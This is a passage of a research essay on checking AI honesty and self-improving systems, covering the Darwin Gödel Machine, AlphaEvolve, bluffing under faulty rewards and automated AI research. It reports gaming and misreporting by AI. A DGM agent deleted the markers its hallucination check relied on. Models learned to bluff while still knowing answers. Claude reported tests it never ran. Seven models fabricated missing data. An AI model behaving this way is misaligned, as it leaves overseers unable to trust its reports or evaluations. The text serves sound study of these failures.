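The directly trained copy shows how much improvement was available. Without it, a poor result might only mean that the findings are unpredictable. Sun and colleagues chose not to use this kind of ratio because models trained on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on the full set, so direct training does not always set an upper limit. A copy trained with random rewards would again be a useful comparison.

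Honesty should be measured separately from ability. Researchers could plant one serious fault in each of 100 papers, ask the model to review them, and then ask about the relevant part of each paper directly in a fresh conversation. If the model identifies 80 faults when asked but mentions only 30 in its reviews, it left out at least 50 that it could recognise. Direct questions can also act as hints, so the test should include sound papers to show how often the model invents faults. Comparing results before and after training would show whether the training changed the model's ability, its reporting, or both.

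Tasks with known but withheld answers can also stand in for tasks that people can't judge. In one test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model reads two blog posts and predicts which one a man wrote. Models are far better at this than people, but the predictions can be checked because the blog records contain the answer. The paper's method used no human labels and looked for a set of labels that fitted together well according to the model. But when a hidden standard counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that standard.

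In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods under less favourable conditions. Some used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained one probe to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it could pick out correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

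No method was reliable across all the tests. Adding a line in which a character agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. With a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Another task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, after training in which at least 99% of examples were safe. The number-comparison probe did best on this task. It ranked a malicious example as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

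### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when training teaches a model to bluff, using a reward computed without the correct answers. They showed models short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one small fault. For example, one function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but the faulty version multiplies by n − 2 instead of n − 1. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, or answer "correct" without giving evidence.

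A valid failing input earns a reward r, an invalid one earns nothing, and the answer "correct" always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov know which functions are faulty, but the reward for "correct" ignores this, as if every fault had escaped the tests. Calling a faulty function correct is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model's failing inputs are valid with probability p, honesty pays better on average when:

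p × r > b

One of the models started with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. But the model also sees correct functions, and rewards for rightly calling those correct make it more likely to call faulty ones correct too. Early in training, this can reduce honesty even when p × r is slightly above b. The effect fades as the model settles on its answers for the correct functions, and honesty recovers.

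The rule was tested on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, with "I don't know" in place of the unchecked answer. Honesty never collapsed when p × r started above b. It usually collapsed when p × r started below b, but it survived in some runs just under that threshold because the model got better at producing valid evidence before bluffing took over. Honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold when the reward for honest answers was replaced by a lottery with the same initial average, which gave no extra reward for better evidence.

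Raising the reward for reporting faults doesn't solve the problem alone. When p × r was three times b, the two code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. On the harder logic puzzles, starting with a reward that favoured honesty and lowering it after p had risen worked better. Models trained this way gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time, compared with 4–15% for models trained at the lower reward from the start.

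On the easier logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had mostly stopped giving honest answers. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can become less honest without losing the ability to work out the answer, although the models were small and the reward was designed to make bluffing possible. The test problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment shows how a faulty reward can damage honesty, but not whether good habits learned on other tasks would carry over.

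### From withheld answers to missing ones

A failure on a withheld-answer test is more informative than a success. If a method fails on questions with known answers, we have little reason to trust it on similar questions whose answers nobody knows. A success is reassuring only if the two kinds of question are alike in the ways that matter, and they may not be. Questions with known answers were usually feasible to settle. Their answers may also be in the model's training data, as published replication results could be. And a capable model might report more carefully on questions that seem to have known answers.

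A disputed question may have no answer to withhold, so a test can at most check whether a method expresses suitable doubt. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed truth value, and measured what share of the variation in each method's scores came from the mathematics. Equal confidence on both would give a share of about 50%. The share was below 60% for every method they tested, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers could detect this overconfidence because they knew which statements were opinions. They warn that in real use, where nobody has such labels, a failure could stay hidden until it did serious harm.

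## Systems that improve themselves: what each kind of check permits

In a self-improvement loop, each approved change becomes part of the system that proposes the next one. The most cautious rule is to accept a change only after proving that it is beneficial.

### Proof before every change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that follows this rule. One part of the program deals with the outside world, and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total of future rewards. The proof searcher tries out possible rewrites until it can prove a statement of this form:

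expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the current code

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current code would let the machine search further, so the proof also establishes that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. The machine can replace its utility function too, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one.

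Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will run millions of times, the time saved outweighs the time spent installing it, and the machine can prove this without calculating either utility exactly. Most useful changes to an AI system are harder to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which can help in one setup but confuse an agent that works differently. The effect depends on how a particular language model responds to the tool, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that.

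A Gödel machine cannot make any improvement it cannot prove, even a large one. Its check is sound but rejects almost everything people would want to change. The guarantee also covers only what the axioms describe. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, and repeat that action forever. The proof would be valid because the machine measures improvement only by reward.

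### Benchmarks in place of proofs

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until capable language-model agents arrived. But the best-known system that followed, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with measurements of each new version on coding benchmarks.

The DGM begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive and gives it the logs of its own benchmark attempts. The agent proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The modified agent then attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to 200.

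An agent doesn't have to beat its parent to join the archive. Its score only affects how often the system picks it for further modification. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their own parents, and a rule that kept only immediate gains would have discarded both.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. These gains came from ordinary engineering, such as replacing one passage of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress tapered off early, which suggests the later agents had become better at improving agents.

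The gains extended beyond the benchmark that guided the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's share, although the best agent from the Polyglot search solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores matter only for what they show about the loop.

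The language model never changed, which limits how far such a loop can go, and the rules for managing the archive also stayed fixed. One run took about two weeks. The design assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks is better at improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

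In a separate experiment, the DGM satisfied a metric without doing what its designers intended. Claude sometimes reported results from tests it had not run, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted the DGM to fix this. They had the agent's program add special markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. A model that invented a tool call would imitate the record, including the markers, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had invented the call.

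The score for avoiding invented calls ran from 0 to 2. One agent legitimately reached 1.67 after a series of changes that included removing invented calls from the text. Another reached 2.0 after two changes by deleting the code that added the markers. The model then had no markers to imitate, and the check found nothing wrong, but the problem remained. The agent had been told not to change the markers and could not see the checking code. Hiding that code made such cheating less frequent but could not prevent it, because the check relied on a record that the agent's own program wrote.

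### Checks outside the system's reach

A loop can avoid that failure if the system being improved cannot alter the checker or the evidence the checker uses. Proof checking comes closest to meeting this condition. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write Lean proofs by practising on a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems that a language model had translated into Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, Lean checked the attempts, and training made the steps of successful proofs more likely. The improved model could then solve harder problems, and those proofs became more training data.

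A poor translation did little harm, because a statement that differs from the original problem can still be useful for training. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. For the hardest ones, it generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original. Later systems have proved much harder theorems, but AlphaProof's training loop is still a clear example of what a sound check allows.

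In theorem proving, Lean can check that each proof is valid, but not that a model retrained on those proofs is better than the previous one. Chen and colleagues' claim that self-play can continue indefinitely "without accepting a false improvement" is therefore right about proofs, leaving aside bugs in the kernel, but not about models. Training on thousands of valid algebra proofs could make a model worse at geometry, and detecting this would take a separate comparison on new problems. The loop also stalls if every attempt at the remaining problems fails, or if nobody supplies new problems worth solving.

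AlphaEvolve, the guess-and-check system mentioned earlier, can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes an edit, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores the edited program. It adds promising programs to the database and repeats the cycle.

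One of AlphaEvolve's results is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The textbook method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels handles the 4 by 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can confirm that AlphaEvolve's method is correct by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication, so there was very little in the check for the search to exploit.

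For engineering problems, the score is usually a running time or a simulation result, and is only as good as the workloads it includes. These results have still been useful. Zhang, Bai and colleagues note that scheduling rules found by AlphaEvolve now run in Google's production systems, and Chen and colleagues consider AlphaEvolve's work on AI infrastructure the clearest case so far of AI output speeding up AI development. The loop can continue as long as better programs exist and the score still reflects what people want. A person still has to choose any new objective.

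People also have to supply the problems. Absolute Zero, a 2025 training method, removes this requirement by having one model both set programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise is about a short program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code checks the answer. The reward for setting an exercise is:

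0 if no attempt succeeds, otherwise 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The model earns no reward for setting an exercise that is impossible or that it always solves. It earns 0.875 for one that it solves one time in eight. As the model gets better at solving, it has to set harder exercises to earn the same reward.

Running the code gives an exact answer when the task is to predict an output. When the task is to write a program, it shows only that the program fits the examples. In neither case does running the code show whether the exercise was worth doing, since pointless arithmetic can be hard to predict and teach very little. Chen and colleagues report that models that set their own exercises tend to settle on the narrow range of problems that earns the most reward, which leaves the solver with too little variety. One study they cite found that collapse is the normal result unless developers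 control both what enters the training data and how rewards are tied to reality.

### Self-agreement as a reward

When there is no proof to check and no code to run, researchers can train a model by treating its most common answer as correct. In *TTRL* ("test-time reinforcement learning", 2025), Zuo and colleagues trained models this way on the same questions later used to test them, without using the correct answers. A small Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, more than doubled. But the experiments with random rewards showed that some of a Qwen model's gain may have little to do with the information in the reward.

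Self-agreement can still bring a real improvement. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 55 of 100 questions, but a single attempt is right only 45% of the time. Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, so accuracy rises towards 55%. On the other 45 questions, the same training strengthens a wrong answer, and the reward gives no way to tell which questions these are. Accuracy can exceed 55%, because practice on one question can help with another, and Zuo and colleagues report exceeding the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote.

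Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this kind of training for longer. At first, their model did about as well as one trained with the correct answers. Later, its accuracy collapsed while its agreement with itself stayed high. This can happen because the training rewards self-agreement, and a model that answers "1" to every question agrees with itself perfectly. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but deciding when to stop requires at least some questions with known answers.

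In DeVilling's Mirror Loop experiment, models that only reread their answers made smaller changes in later rounds, without becoming more accurate. Training on self-agreement can do more damage because each round builds the model's mistakes into its weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops get worse over time, but that developers don't have to close them completely. Nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs to keep improving.

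### How errors accumulate

A check that seems accurate enough for a single decision may not be accurate enough for a long series of them. Suppose a check catches 99% of harmful changes and its errors are independent. If a system proposes 200 harmful changes, then:

chance of adopting at least one = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

On average, the system adopts two of the harmful changes. To keep the chance of adopting any below 5%, the check could miss no more than about one in 4,000.

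Only harmful proposals count towards the 200, but an automated system can reach that number quickly. If it makes a proposal every ten minutes and one in ten is harmful, it will have made 200 harmful proposals in two weeks.

The calculation assumes that the check stays as good as it was at the start. If an adopted change makes the check miss 10% of harmful changes instead of 1%, the system has an 88% chance of adopting at least one of the next 20 harmful proposals. The errors also may not be independent. A system that learns which kinds of change pass the check will propose more of them, as happens when a model trains on a faulty reward.

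Keeping every earlier version of a system lets people go back to one from before a mistake. The DGM's archive makes this possible, but somebody has to notice the mistake first.

### Testing one version after another

If a loop uses one benchmark to choose among many versions, the winner's score will tend to be too high. Suppose 80 versions of an agent are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. On 200 tasks, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 80 will score about 59% on average. That version would score about 50% on new tasks.

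The DGM's Polyglot results are consistent with this effect. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the best agent solved 38%, compared with 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent solved about 14% of both. The measured gain was therefore 24 points on the tasks used for selection and 16.5 on the full set. With only 50 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but selection makes a difference in this direction more likely.

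Keeping the benchmark secret is not enough to prevent inflated scores. Lu's example can be put in numbers. A hidden test is one task chosen at random from 100, and each new version of the system can solve only one task, a different one each time. Any particular version has a 1% chance of passing. But even though the system never sees the test, each rejection rules out one task, so the loop is certain to produce a passing version by the 100th attempt, and that version is no better than the first.

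Fresh tasks solve this problem at a price. In Lu's procedure, the old and new versions attempt the same m new tasks, and each task yields a difference in score between −1 and 1. The new version replaces the old one only if:

average difference > required gain + allowance for mismatch + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of wrongly approving the change, and the allowance covers any difference between the test and real use. If the required gain and the allowance are both zero, δ is 5%, and exactly one version succeeds on each of 16 tasks, the new version must succeed on at least 13.

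Small improvements require far more tasks. With δ still at 5%, it takes about 2,400 tasks for an average advantage of 5 percentage points to count. If the run may make 200 comparisons and the total risk has to stay at 5%, δ falls to 0.025% for each comparison, which then takes about 6,600 tasks. At $200 a task, the low end of the range that Barber and Denain reported for training tasks, new tasks for one comparison would cost about $1.3 million. Lu's rule is deliberately cautious, and more precise statistical methods need fewer tasks when the two versions get the same result on most tasks.

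If a system improves on every benchmark task but gets worse in real use, adding more tasks of the same kind only makes people more confident in the wrong conclusion. The allowance for mismatch is meant to cover this, but its size has to come from evidence other than the benchmark results.

### Finding solutions faster and accepting more of them

A self-improving system may solve more tasks because it finds acceptable solutions faster, or because a change to its permissions or its checker lets it get solutions accepted for tasks where that was previously impossible. Lu's experiment with small logic programs separates these two kinds of progress.

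At the largest size, each program takes eight binary inputs and combines them in pairs through a tree of seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. That makes 3^7 = 2,187 programs, all of which compute different functions. Trying them one by one takes an average of (2,187 + 1)/2 = 1,094 calls to the checker.

A search that reuses the inputs on which earlier candidates failed needs only about 10 calls to the checker, because each rejection comes with an input the candidate got wrong, and the search then skips every other candidate that gets it wrong. It never skips a correct program, so both methods solve the same tasks. This reduces computing by less than it reduces calls, because the computer still has to test the skipped candidates on the stored inputs.

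Lu also ran the experiment with tighter permissions, under which only the four gates next to the inputs could change and the other three stayed as AND. This left 81 solvable targets. One target that became impossible is a program that outputs 1 when the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. When the first four inputs are 1 and the last four are 0, the output should be 1. AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into a zero, so the second half of the tree sends a 0 to the final gate, which is AND and therefore outputs 0. No search can find this program unless someone allows the final gate to change.

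By this standard, the DGM's gains on coding benchmarks were improvements in search. The tests would have accepted the same patches from the start, and the agent got better at producing them. AlphaEvolve's matrix method would likewise have passed its check at any time. Better search can be extremely valuable, but it doesn't extend checking to new kinds of work. That takes new permissions, tests or definitions, and each needs its own evidence of soundness, because weakening a checker also makes it accept more.

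### AI research by AI

Some parts of AI research have good automatic checks, including most of the work of running experiments, while others have none. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that carried out four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and methods, ran the training, and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked 8th out of roughly 4,000.

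Partway through, the system's internal development score kept reaching new highs while the external score did not change. The system detected this and began to count a very high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It is encouraging that the loop corrected for a failing proxy, but it could do so only because it had an external score for comparison.

Anthropic has tried a similar approach in safety research with what it calls automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on alignment problems and receive scores for their results. Weak-to-strong training is the kind of problem that suits such agents. It asks how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker and less accurate one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual measure is:

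share of the gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

The strong model's best score is its score when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the best score is 90%, and an agent's new method reaches 84%, the method has recovered 80% of the gap between the weak model's score and the best score. An agent can use this measure to test hundreds of ideas.

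Calculating the score requires correct answers, so it measures success only on tasks that people can already check, not on the ones alignment researchers care about most. A method could also raise the score by exploiting a quirk of the data, such as a tendency for correct answers to be longer.

Judging a whole piece of research is harder than computing a score. In a test called ResearchArena, several coding agents carried out entire research projects. When an automated reviewer saw only the papers, the best agent's work matched the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Chen and colleagues, reviews that also covered the code and data showed that the paper-only reviews were too favourable. In another test, seven leading models received projects whose data were missing. All seven made up data instead of reporting that the work was impossible, although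 some disclosed the fabrication.

The choice of research direction has no comparable check. The value of a direction may take years to become clear, and nobody can observe what the same effort would have produced elsewhere. Citations, benchmark gains and reviewers' scores are available sooner, but a system that optimises them will favour questions with measurable answers over important ones. Chen and colleagues add that a loop can be honest, stable and well grounded while pursuing a question that is no longer worth answering. The loop's own scores would not reveal this, because they are all calculated with the question held fixed.

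Certifying that a successor is aligned is even harder, because no set of tests can cover every situation the new model will meet. A Gödel machine would require a proof instead, but that proof would need a formal statement of what people value and a mathematical account of how the successor will behave.

Lu points to another obstacle that better search cannot remove. Suppose a system cannot determine which of two goals people have in mind, and no output satisfies both. A checker that is sound whichever goal they intend must reject every output. To accept any output, it needs information about which goal is intended. If only people can provide that information, they must do so, though perhaps only once, when they write the specification.

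### Whether better evaluators can close the gap

Many researchers argue that a fixed benchmark eventually stops being useful, so the evaluator should be improved along with the system it judges. They expect the methods that improve other AI systems to work on evaluators too, since evaluators are themselves models and programs. Chen and colleagues found at least five otherwise unconnected lines of work that took this approach in 2026. If AI systems learned to judge research proposals reliably, they could take over some of the work that now requires people.

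Some evidence supports this view. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran a self-improvement loop on Veritas, their system for writing verifiers. Each round changed the system's instructions or tools, and the change was kept only if the resulting verifiers agreed better with official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. Four of the 32 rounds produced a change that met this condition. Xu and colleagues let a rubric-based verifier evolve while an agent worked through a series of open-ended tasks. A new verifier could replace the current one only if it better distinguished responses from deliberately damaged copies. This accounted for part of the agent's modest gains.

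Each project relied on a standard that its loop could not change: Veritas used the official verdicts, Xu and colleagues used a fixed set of damaged responses, and A-Evolve-Training used its leaderboard. The loops extended the use of a trusted standard but did not create one. Without such a standard, an evaluator may make the same mistakes as the system it judges, and so may a second evaluator that checks the first. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether evaluators that improve alongside a system escape this problem or only move it to the next level of evaluation.

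Changing the evaluator also makes progress hard to measure. Suppose version 4 of an agent scores 70% under the old rubric and version 5 scores 80% under a new one. The agent may have improved, or the new rubric may be more lenient. To find out, someone has to score both versions with the same rubric and justify the choice of rubric.

An evaluator must be open to change if it is to improve, but this also creates a safety risk. The DGM's deleted markers illustrate the danger of letting a system change what its evaluation depends on. One line of work that Chen and colleagues describe concludes that safety controls must run outside the agent's own software. Developers could let the system propose changes to its evaluator and require separate approval for each one. Errors would accumulate across these approvals too, and they could do more harm because a bad evaluator affects every later decision.

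Researchers could test the optimistic view by building a sequence of evaluators in which each approves the next without an outside standard. They could then compare the evaluators' verdicts with withheld outcomes, such as whether published findings replicated. If later evaluators predicted those outcomes better than earlier ones, that would be good evidence that evaluators can improve without a fixed standard, at least on questions of that kind. The test would be much harder to run for judgments about a successor's alignment, because the most informative outcomes would be serious failures in use.
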